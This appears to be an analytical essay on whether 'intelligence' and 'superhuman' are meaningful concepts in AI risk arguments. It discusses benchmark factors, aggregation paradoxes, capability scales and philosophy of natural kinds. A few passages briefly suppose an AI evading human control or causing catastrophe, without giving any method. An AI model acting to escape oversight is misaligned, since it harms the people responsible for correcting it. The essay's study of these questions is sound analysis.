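Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

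Schools are an example of how the contingent explanation could work. Rich schools can hire good teachers in every subject, so a school with excellent math results will often have an excellent orchestra. But better math teaching doesn't improve the orchestra, and if a school dismissed its music teachers, its orchestra would get worse even if its math results stayed excellent. The correlation would be real and would support predictions as long as rich schools kept paying for both.

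Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, but Epoch AI found a small clue in the variance that the general factor doesn't explain. In its data, the first component accounted for about half of the variance. A second, much smaller component separated models that were good at practical tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that were good at interpreting images and at advanced math. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on practical programming work, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced math, which slightly favors the contingent explanation.

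This evidence is weak, as Epoch AI admits, because the second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce and many of the scores were estimates that filled gaps in the data. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if improving one ability improved them all. But training on one industry's tasks might still help with many others.

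A better test would be to benchmark models on an unusual skill that no developer had trained for and see whether the scores still followed the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

The answer affects how well we can infer a dangerous ability from a harmless one. If the deep explanation is right, a model's skill at math and programming is evidence about almost any other intellectual skill, including ones that nobody has trained or tested. If the contingent explanation is right, it is evidence mainly about skills that developers are also trying to improve. Those include long-range planning, which customers will pay for, so we could expect planning to keep improving along with programming on either explanation. But customers have little reason to pay for skill at evading human control. On the contingent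 explanation, a model's benchmark scores would be weak evidence about that skill, except to the extent that it depends on abilities developers want to sell, such as planning and programming.

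## What superhuman means if intelligence is a cluster

The risk argument depends on how a model compares with people. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to that, though they are a good guide to how it compares with other models. If "intelligent" covers a cluster of abilities, "more intelligent than humans" could mean at least three things, and a machine could be superhuman in one sense but not in another.

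### Three readings of "more intelligent"

The strictest reading of "superhuman" is domination. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability considered and better at one or more. Good's ultraintelligent machine dominates every human being. To apply this reading, you need a list of abilities and a way to tell which system is better at each, but you don't need to know by how much or which abilities matter most.

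On a looser reading, a superhuman system is better than humans at most of the things that matter. Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" is a demanding version of this. Applying it requires choosing which abilities matter and deciding how to count them. If you split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, a system that is better than humans at all three gains two more wins without having improved.

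The remaining reading is a higher score on a weighted index, which multiplies each ability's score by a weight and adds up the results. This reading needs the most information. A ten-point gap has to mean the same amount anywhere on a scale, and you need both the weights and a way to convert between a gap in mathematics and a gap in planning. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* also points out that the abilities may not all have the same type of scale. Reaction time has a true zero, for example, while a vocabulary test may only rank people.

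D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study words like "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", whose use depends on several underlying qualities. They compare combining these qualities into an overall verdict with combining voters' preferences into an election result, so they can apply a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Suppose you know only how candidates rank on each ability, and you want a rule that turns any set of these rankings into a consistent overall order. The rule should rank one candidate above another if it is better at every ability, compare any two candidates without looking at the others, and not let one ability settle every case. Arrow proved that no such rule exists for three or more candidates.

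Each of the three readings gives something up. Domination leaves many pairs unranked, because if each system is better at something, neither dominates the other. Counting wins can produce a circle, as these invented scores show:

| | Writing | Mathematics | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| System B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| System C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B at writing and mathematics, B beats C at writing and driving, and C beats A at mathematics and driving. On this reading, A is more intelligent than B, B than C, and C than A. An index avoids both problems, but it needs more information than the rankings contain.

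D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the most likely conclusion is that such comparisons are often vague, because several ways of weighting the qualities are acceptable. A comparison is then definitely true if it is true on every acceptable weighting. This fits Alexander's examples well. Tyson is stronger than the grandmother on any sensible weighting, but whether he is stronger than Schwarzenegger depends on the weighting.

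It also shows that one thing can be definitely more intelligent than another even if it is worse at some abilities. Suppose a machine is three standard deviations ahead of the average person at nine abilities and three behind at a tenth. The average person ranks higher only if the tenth ability carries more than half of the total weight. Anyone who thinks no single ability deserves that much weight must agree that the machine ranks higher.

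They also consider not requiring the rule to cover unrealistic cases. They suggest that a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning is so unlikely that we may not mind if the rule gives no verdict. That is reasonable for people, but engineers routinely build machines with profiles like this.

### How often one mind dominates another

Suppose we compare two randomly chosen people on ten abilities, each following a bell curve. If the abilities are independent, the chance that the first person is better at all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The second person has the same chance, so one of them is better than the other at all ten about 0.2 percent of the time.

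If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to about 18 percent. We can write the first person's lead at ability i as S + Uᵢ, where S is shared by all the abilities and Uᵢ is specific to that one. A correlation of 0.5 means that S and each Uᵢ have the same variance. The first person wins everywhere if all ten values of U are greater than −S. Since −S and the ten values of U are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, the chance that −S is the lowest is 1/11. The second person has the same chance of winning everywhere, so the total is 2/11, or 2/(k + 1) for k abilities.

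People's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, neither person dominates in more than four out of five random pairs, because each is better than the other at something.

By contrast, a machine three standard deviations above the human mean at all ten abilities dominates more than 98.6 percent of people, whatever the correlations between the abilities. Only 0.135 percent of people beat it at each ability, so even if nobody beat it at more than one, those who beat it at something would add up to 1.35 percent of the population. That is still up to about 100 million people. To satisfy Good's definition, the machine would have to beat the best person alive at every ability. If the bell curve holds that far out, the best of eight billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean.

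If one of the machine's ten abilities is lowered to three standard deviations below the human mean, the machine can dominate only people who are no better than it at that ability, or about 1 person in 740. It still outscores nearly everybody on an equally weighted index. Its average falls from 3 to 2.4, and if the abilities correlate at 0.5, only about 1 person in 1,650 has a higher average.

The leading AI systems have uneven profiles of this sort. AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, but when researchers measured people and models on the same scales in August 2026, human experts were still ahead of the best models on abstract puzzles. On the domination reading, a system that fails even one such puzzle is not more intelligent than a person who can solve it. That seems too strict for a system that can do research mathematics, which is a good reason not to make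 domination the ordinary meaning of "superhuman".

### Why the best at one thing is rarely the best at another

Uneven profiles also appear among the most able people. Lewis (2015) observes in *Why the tails come apart* that height helps in basketball, but thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player don't play professionally. Similarly, the tennis players with the hardest serves are good but not the very best.

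One explanation is that too much of a useful trait does harm, as when extreme height makes a player clumsy. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but not needed to explain the pattern. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. For every ten people more than four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, there are over 400 above three. About ten of those 400 will also be at least two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, so their combined scores will be five or more. The ten most intelligent people will mostly be near average in conscientiousness, with combined scores not far above four. The richest people will therefore probably come from the larger group, even though being extremely intelligent doesn't make anyone poorer.

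The same thing happens with two correlated abilities. If someone is z standard deviations above the mean at one ability, and the correlation is r, the best prediction for the other is r × z. Someone who is one in a million at the first ability is about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.7, close to that between the two parts of the SAT, the best prediction for their other ability is about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly one in 2,300. The chance that they are also one in a million at the other ability is about 2 percent.

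A reader commenting on *Why the tails come apart* adds that choosing people by their total score can turn a positive correlation between abilities negative. If a college admits students whose verbal and math scores add up to about the same total, those who are better at one will tend to be worse at the other. We should therefore expect some apparent trade-offs among the few AI models with the highest overall scores, even if abilities rise together across models in general.

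In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) applies the idea to words. Happiness combines several things, including positive emotions, satisfaction with one's life and a sense of meaning. Two people can have slightly different ideas of how these combine and never notice, because they agree about ordinary cases. They disagree only about extreme cases, where someone has a lot of one and little of another.

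This is relevant to Alexander's later defense of "intelligence". People learned the word from examples such as toddlers, classmates and Einstein, among whom the abilities mostly rise and fall together. They never had to decide how much skill at arithmetic makes up for a given lack of common sense. With a machine, that question can easily arise, and two competent speakers may then disagree without either having made a mistake.

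### Past the best human

A standard deviation in these calculations measures how much people differ. Saying that a machine is three standard deviations above the mean tells us what share of people it beats. Once it beats everyone, there are no more people to compare it with, so "ten standard deviations" has no meaning unless we define the scale some other way.

Similarly, correlations between abilities in people may not hold for machines. Suppose a pocket calculator is ten standard deviations above the human mean at arithmetic. If arithmetic and reading have a correlation of 0.7, we would predict that the calculator is seven standard deviations above the mean at reading, which would make it a better reader than anyone alive, but it can't read at all. Such predictions work for people because whatever makes them good at arithmetic usually also helps them read, and a calculator has nothing like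 that.

The example also shows that the separation of extremes doesn't necessarily protect us from a machine that is superhuman in many abilities. If a correlation of 0.7 carried over to machines, a large enough lead in one ability would make us expect superhuman levels in the rest, even though the machine probably wouldn't be the best at them and the gap between that ability and the others would keep growing. This expectation depends on whether the correlation carries over to machines at all.

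In a later essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) suggests why it carries over so badly. Human brains are much alike, so one line through the population describes people's abilities fairly well. Language models are also much alike, but the line that describes their abilities points in a somewhat different direction. Lewis adds that we call the AI profile jagged only because we treat ours as smooth, and imagines a bat scientist reporting that humans have "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

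### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds can be ranked, even roughly, on one scale. They call this idea the linear model. In the usual version of the model, AI starts as narrow systems below human level, reaches human level, and then becomes superintelligent.

They object first that "human level" is an unstable standard. People once counted chess as a high point of human intellect, but stopped once computers mastered it. The standard is also vague, because it depends on how someone weights the different tasks. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number. And the standard favors the tasks that humans happen to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell,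 and humans can't sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Blaming a language model for failing in a desert without electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for how we perform in the sea.

If a single general ability lay behind all these tasks, we could try to measure it, which would partly answer the objections. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Seeing the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no reason to think it draws on the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of what human minds do. They propose instead that general intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Any single score for this capacity would be arbitrary, because there are so many possible goals and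 environments, and so many ways to classify and weight them.

They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture in ways people wouldn't notice and cause a program to label it wrongly. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions too, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So neither one absurd mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has broad abilities.

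Much of this is convincing, especially for comparisons between humans and machines, but the point about IQ scores needs a limit. Among language models, a high score on one benchmark is good evidence of high scores on others, so we can learn something about a model by comparing its score on a single benchmark with other models' scores. The paper also relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with a century of results showing that scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively (the "positive manifold").

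Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Similarly, a machine could be more intelligent than a human on almost any plausible weighting of abilities, even if there is no fact about how intelligent either is.

They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours, and that uneven systems are therefore much likelier than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. The difference in architecture is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but a weaker reason to expect any of them to stay below ours, because a system could be slightly better than every human at some tasks and vastly better at others. Chess engines choose their moves quite differently from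 people, and the best of them no longer lose to people.

### Are humans general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, give a different argument against the human standard in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence only seems general to people because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, but modern programs beat him easily and aren't especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. Evolution made people skilled at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see.

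Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides could be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without those limits.

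The Carlsen example is less of a problem for the risk argument than it seems, because "superhuman" is a comparison. We can know that a program plays chess better than Carlsen without deciding whether Carlsen is good in some absolute sense. The word works well for a single ability with a clear test.

Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialization partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. They also point out that a system with limited resources has to divide them among its tasks, and that training on one task can make a system worse at another. They conclude that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is very unlikely to match a specialist at either.

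But the theorem concerns performance over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern that anyone could learn. The problems people care about do have patterns, and one system may be good at many of them. Even if a specialist would always beat a generalist with the same resources, a superintelligence only has to beat people, not specialist machines.

In place of human-level AI, the paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and learn useful tasks they can't. It would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills. This is domination again, except that the system only has to be able to learn to be better than humans, not already be better. So although the paper rejects generality, it recommends a machine nearly as formidable as Good's. Measuring the speed of learning doesn't avoid the weighting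 problem either, because one system may learn languages faster while another learns to handle tools faster, and the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are important.

### Order without distance

Even if everyone agreed that one system was more intelligent than another, they would still need a way to measure how much more. Lewis argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability that can do this. Some scales only rank things. On others, such as Celsius, equal gaps mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because "twice as much" only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, like Kelvin.

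Scores on a reasonable benchmark are evidence of who is better, but they don't show the size of the difference in ability. Although they look like the last type, since 60 percent is one and a half times 40 percent, somebody who gets six questions right on a math test isn't one and a half times as good at math as somebody who gets four.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation, although it looks more scientific. Suppose you take its formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), and replace every model's capability C with c = e^C and every benchmark's difficulty D with d = e^D. The formula becomes:

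expected score = cᵃ / (cᵃ + dᵃ)

This predicts exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could favor one version over the other. But three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale have capabilities of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. Their order is the same, but the equal steps between them have become very unequal. According to Lewis, we stipulate the distances when we choose the curve.

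A popular alternative is the time horizon, developed by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Minutes have a true zero, but capability may not be proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If we count doublings instead, the update added about 1.3, while getting from one minute to 293 took more than eight.

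Lewis finds the first reading absurd and suspects that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Steady improvement in ability would then look like exponential growth in time horizons. He doesn't claim that counting doublings gives the true scale either. He argues that nobody has the scale needed to say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

This weakens some versions of the risk argument more than others. Domination is unaffected because it uses only order. A weighted index is seriously weakened because it depends on distances. Chalmers's mouse comparison falls in between, since it requires comparing two gaps but not measuring either. Lewis allows that we can sometimes compare gaps. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger than the first. He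 adds that such judgments become less reliable when the things being compared fall short in different ways, as a mouse and a future machine surely would.

The risk argument may not need distances, because a small lead can decide a competition. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob and that an employer can reliably detect differences of 1 percent, so Alice will get nearly every job they both apply for. The outcome depends on both how much better one competitor is and how reliably the better one wins. A machine therefore might not have to be vastly more intelligent than people to win most contests with them. Even a vast lead might gain it little in a contest where luck mattered more than skill.

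### Treating intelligence as a list

Defenders of the risk argument could grant nearly everything in these criticisms. Even if there is no single scale and "intelligence" is only a convenient name for a list of abilities, a machine could be dangerous because of particular abilities, such as finding flaws in computer security, deceiving people or making long plans. The machine in the earlier example does not dominate anybody, but that is little reassurance if it is far below average only at folding laundry.

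Goldfeder and colleagues point out that humans are very useful without being general, and infer that AI doesn't have to be general to be powerful. If AI can do useful work without being general, it probably doesn't need to be general to do harm either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report a related warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that if we expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman, a system that is brilliant at some things and poor at others could catch us off guard.

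The reply is good, but it makes the defenders' task harder. When they used the word "intelligence", they could infer that a machine with some impressive abilities would probably have the others. With a list, they have to say which abilities would be enough to cause a catastrophe and give evidence for each. A machine's uneven abilities can also favor people. If escaping human control takes five abilities and a machine is very bad at one of them, its skill at the other four may not help unless it can get people or other machines to make up for the weakness.

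A list at least makes the claims easier to check. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises tracking particular milestones instead of combining them into one number. Lewis likewise recommends asking specific questions where possible, such as whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk. Evidence on that question includes reported incidents, newly discovered software flaws, the price of insurance against attacks and tests of what models can do. Each is imperfect, but insurers can price the risk without deciding whether AI is intelligent.

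## Naming a phenomenon before it can be defined

One can answer a request for a definition of "intelligence" by replacing the word with a list of dangerous abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead keep the word and deny that they need to define it precisely. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The book's online supplement responds to readers who doubt that intelligence is a meaningful concept.

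Yudkowsky and Soares point out that over the last thirty years, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. This reflects a real difference between the species. Something about human brains lets people design drugs, fight wars and walk on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "intelligence", because it is useful to have a word for a natural phenomenon that people have observed, even if nobody fully understands it yet.

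Intelligence has been compared to fire. A forest fire can burn people whether or not they know any chemistry, and people made fires long before anyone understood combustion.

### Harm, building and naming

Yudkowsky and Soares draw separate conclusions about harm, building and naming, and the fire comparison doesn't support them all equally well.

Something can harm people who can't define it, so the lack of a definition of "intelligence" doesn't show that AI is safe. But the same is true of dangers that don't exist. If dragons attacked a town, the townspeople would burn even if they couldn't define "dragon". The supplement's own example is also conditional. If machines covered the Earth with their infrastructure and boiled the oceans with waste heat, we would die whatever "intelligence" meant. The book's later chapters contain the argument that this could really happen, and the fire comparison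 adds nothing to it.

People can also build things they can't define. Smiths smelted iron thousands of years before anyone discovered oxygen. They only needed to tell when they had succeeded. Similarly, developers of language models scored them on how well they predicted text, and the models learned to write, calculate and program although nobody had settled what intelligence is. But recognizing something doesn't guarantee that you can make it. Alchemists could recognize gold, and they tried for centuries to make it from other metals, which no chemical process can do.

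A word can refer to a real thing before anyone can define that thing. Philosophers have studied this closely, but their conclusions depend on what kind of thing the word names.

### Naming what a mind does

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to refer to capabilities, whatever inner processes produce them. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, they compare the word to "engine". A physicist might explain that word by pointing to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and to a rock as something that isn't an engine. If pressed for a definition, the physicist might say that an engine turns other kinds of energy into motion. The definition has to describe what engines do, because a rocket and a hamster have almost nothing in common inside.

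One account divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it toward some outcome. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any person, and the chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate better than anyone, though neither works like a brain.

Prediction is the easier of the two to score. Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue and a 20 percent chance that it is grey. If somebody pays you in proportion to the probability you gave to the right answer, exaggerating is profitable. Claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (The supplement leaves out the second product and gets 0.64, which doesn't affect the point.) Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. If you report a probability q for blue, your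 average score is:

0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.8, your real opinion. Answering 0.8 scores about −0.50 on average, and claiming to be 99 percent sure scores about −0.93. The logarithm also gives you the same total whether you treat color and wetness as one question or two. The probability that the sky is blue and the ground dry is the probability of blue multiplied by the probability of dry given blue, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

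Steering has no such neutral score, because you can't judge how well someone is steering without knowing where they want to go. Someone who ends up with a pineapple pizza has steered well if they love pineapple and badly if they hate it.

So we can rank two forecasters without defining intelligence if they answer the same questions. But the logarithmic score doesn't determine which questions to ask. If one machine is better at forecasting share prices and another at forecasting rain, somebody has to decide how much each subject counts, as they would when ranking a language model against a self-driving car.

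Using "intelligence" as a label for capabilities answers a common objection. A critic could say that a machine that did excellent science thousands of times faster than people wasn't truly intelligent because it reached its conclusions in an alien way. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this might be correct on some definitions, but they say the machine would change the world just as much. They don't mind if people define the word differently elsewhere.

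### Knowing examples without a definition

In Plato's dialogue *Hippias Major*, Socrates describes a rude questioner who asks how he can call any speech beautiful when he can't say what beauty is. In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach named the mistake behind such questions the Socratic fallacy. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2004) quotes the two assumptions Geach found in Plato's Socrates. One is that you can't know you are applying a word correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it. The other is that giving examples doesn't help you find out what the word means.

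Anyone who accepts both assumptions will find it very hard to begin an inquiry. The natural way to find a definition is to collect clear examples and see what they share, but they can't count any example as clear until they have the definition. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", and that examples are sometimes more useful than a definition.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates made this mistake. Wolfsdorf argues that Plato meant him to hold the first assumption, at least about virtue. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith think he held only that you need a definition to judge in general which things are virtuous, so you might still recognize a few without one. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) maintains there is no fallacy, because the principle follows harmlessly from Plato's theory of knowledge. But on that theory nobody knows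 that chemists are more intelligent than chimpanzees, which is a much stricter sense of "know" than the one we use when we discuss dangers.

Geach's point is good support for Yudkowsky and Soares. He said that people can have a useful discussion if they broadly agree on either examples or a criterion. But if they agree on neither, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word, and the discussion is futile.

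Nearly everyone agrees about the intelligence of chemists and chimpanzees, but not about that of machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that generally intelligent machines already exist. Other researchers think that nothing, human or machine, has general intelligence. Agreement about chemists and chimpanzees does little to settle this dispute, and Brickhouse and Smith's milder principle seems right here: you may recognize easy cases without a definition and still need one for hard ones.

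### Naming a kind from samples

In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke describes how a word can refer to something its users don't understand. In his example, people point at some lumps and declare that gold is whatever kind of thing those lumps, or almost all of them, belong to, without knowing what the lumps have in common. Chemists find out much later that gold is the element with atomic number 79. Kripke says "almost all" because a few of the lumps may be fool's gold, which people can throw out once they notice the mistake.

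People may even be wrong about the features they use to recognize gold. Suppose gold looks yellow only because of an optical illusion near the mines. Kripke thinks the newspapers would announce that gold is really blue, and that nobody would conclude that gold doesn't exist.

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, reached a similar view independently. If you point at a glass and say "this is water", you set a standard, and anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff we normally call water. Putnam adds that you don't need to be able to apply the standard yourself. He can't tell an elm from a beech, but when he says "elm" he refers to elms, because he can rely on people who know the difference. According to the encyclopedia article *Natural Kinds*, another benefit of this account is that scientists with very different theories of electrons can still be talking about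 the same things.

In the same way, "intelligence" could refer to whatever explains the achievements of chemists and engineers, and scientists could keep correcting our beliefs about it. But speakers who are unsure whether a lump of metal is gold can take it to a metallurgist, while no expert has a test that would settle whether a machine is intelligent.

Kripke's account also conflicts with the one Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. Kripke denies that "tiger" expresses a cluster concept, because an animal that only looks like a tiger isn't one. If "intelligence" worked the same way, a machine that could do everything a chemist does might only seem intelligent, because its internal workings are so unlike a brain's. Yudkowsky and Soares have to reject that conclusion because they use "intelligence" to label capabilities, which makes the word much more like "engine" than like "gold" for them.

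Putnam's version suits them better. He says two samples are the same kind of thing if they are alike in important ways, and that importance depends on our interests. Suppose explorers on Mars find animals that look just like tigers but have silicon-based chemistry. Putnam says whether they are tigers depends on context. A geneticist would have good reason to say no, and an explorer running from one would have good reason to say yes. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's theory of natural kinds and their names is not the same as Kripke's*, stresses that Putnam always made natural kinds relative to interests in this way and never believed in essences. Someone worried about AI has the explorer's interests, so they can reasonably classify machines by what the machines can do.

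### Phlogiston

Pointing can also fail to pick out anything. In the 18th century, many chemists believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning materials combine with oxygen instead, so "phlogiston" had never named anything.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor says the same of general intelligence. In an October 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she calls it "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real". Researchers once thought people had a general intelligence that a machine would need to copy, but now they divide intelligence into many capabilities that can occur in different combinations. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Vallor urges scientists to help remove the concept from research and policy, as they did with phlogiston and the aether, the medium once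 supposed to carry light.

The history of phlogiston supports her only in part, because chemists used "phlogiston" for a supposed cause and "burning" for what everyone could see. Lavoisier's theory replaced the phlogiston theory, but burning was no less real, and fire could still injure people who had heard of neither theory.

"General intelligence" is like "phlogiston" if it means a single ability that produces all the others. That ability may not exist, and the correlations among people's test scores don't prove that it does. But Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" more like "burning", as a name for something people can observe before they can explain it. According to malm, in *75 Years of the Turing Test*, Vallor told a meeting at the Royal Society that we should stop asking whether a machine is intelligent and ask what exactly it does. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with most of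 that, and Vallor seems to need a word like theirs, since she wants leaders to ask which "cluster of intelligent capabilities" people and the planet need.

4gravitons replies to Vallor with the example of a word processor. Processing words takes many separate capabilities, and no scientist would treat it as one natural ability. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is, and the machines transformed office work without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. Similarly, "artificial general intelligence" could mean a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough that people stop paying humans to do them. 4gravitons considers this meaning coherent because many such tasks come bundled together, but warns against extrapolating the idea of general intelligence to any future machine.

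Defenders of the risk argument therefore avoid Vallor's charge only while they use "intelligence" to describe what they have observed. If they infer from a machine's skill at mathematics that it is also good at planning, because both take intelligence, they assume that something links the two abilities. That assumption could be wrong, as the theory of phlogiston was.

### Jade

Sometimes a name picks out more than one thing. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, says that until the 1860s "jade" behaved in every way like the name of a natural kind. It now covers two minerals: jadeite, a compound of sodium and aluminum, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam notes that the two nonetheless have the same unusual texture.

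Kripke doesn't think there is a rule for such cases. If the lumps called gold had turned out to be of two kinds, people might have said that there were two kinds of gold, or dropped the word. Putnam adds that if samples have too many hidden structures, or none in common, surface features decide what the word applies to. In his example, tuberculosis has a single underlying cause, but even the clearest cases of some other diseases share only a group of symptoms. On his view, then, a word that people introduce by pointing may end up expressing a cluster concept.

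Human and machine intelligence may be related as jadeite and nephrite are. If so, we could safely infer only some things about one from the other. A carver who has worked with nephrite knows roughly how jadeite will feel, but a chemist who has analyzed only nephrite would be wrong to assume that jadeite has the same composition. Similarly, a working program will run whether a person or a machine wrote it. But people tire, forget and lose their nerve because of how they are made, and a machine that programs equally well may do none of these things.

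### What separates humans from chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees may not identify what Yudkowsky and Soares think it does. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without any chemistry. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success largely to culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation learns from the last and adds to. European explorers starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers had not learned how to find and prepare the food. At the Royal Society meeting that malm describes, the computer scientist Alan Kay said that people can invent ways of acting that are much smarter than they are, and that science is an artificial intelligence we have already made.

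Defenders can correctly answer that culture needs brains able to absorb it, so a chimpanzee at a modern university would win no prizes. But a brilliant person in the Ice Age would win none either. Winning prizes requires both the brain and the culture, so counting prizes doesn't show how much of the gap is due to brains.

Kripke mentions Geach's view that pointing is always ambiguous. If you point at Richard Nixon and say "Nixon", you have to make clear that you are naming the man and not his nose. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly narrow down what they are naming when they say that the difference has to do with our brains and how we use them. But that description still covers at least two abilities, solving new problems alone and learning from other people, and it leaves out the stock of knowledge that chemists inherit.

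These possibilities lead to different expectations about AI. If humans dominate chimpanzees because each human is a better problem-solver, a single machine that solved problems much better than we do might gain a similar advantage over us. If humans dominate mainly because of accumulated knowledge, one brilliant machine would be less of a threat by itself, because new knowledge often takes slow experiments and many contributors. But machines may be well placed to benefit from culture too, because language models learn from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a developer can run many copies of one model at once.

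### Predicting something nobody has seen

The fire comparison is weakest as a guide to the future, because people had seen plenty of fires before they needed to fear the next one, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "intelligence" labels something we have observed, but to warn about superintelligence they need to know which properties of the known cases will carry over to it.

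Kripke's account doesn't help with this. He says that we recognize new members of a kind by the apparent features of a sample, but that those features may turn out to be peculiar to the sample. Even if every piece of gold we have found is yellow, some gold could still be white.

The sun shows how badly this can go wrong. If you counted it as a fire because it is bright and hot, you would be right to expect that it could burn you, but wrong to expect that it needs air or will soon run out of fuel. A ball of coal with the sun's mass, giving off heat at the sun's rate, would last about 5,000 years. The sun has lasted more than four billion because its heat comes from nuclear fusion. You couldn't have worked out which expectations were sound just from knowing how to use the word "fire". The mistaken ones didn't err on the side of caution either, since they implied that you could put the sun out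 by cutting off its air.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* that they need only observe that AI systems are getting better at an ever-wider range of skills and will eventually surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance. They say this doesn't require placing language models, humans and fruit flies on one scale.

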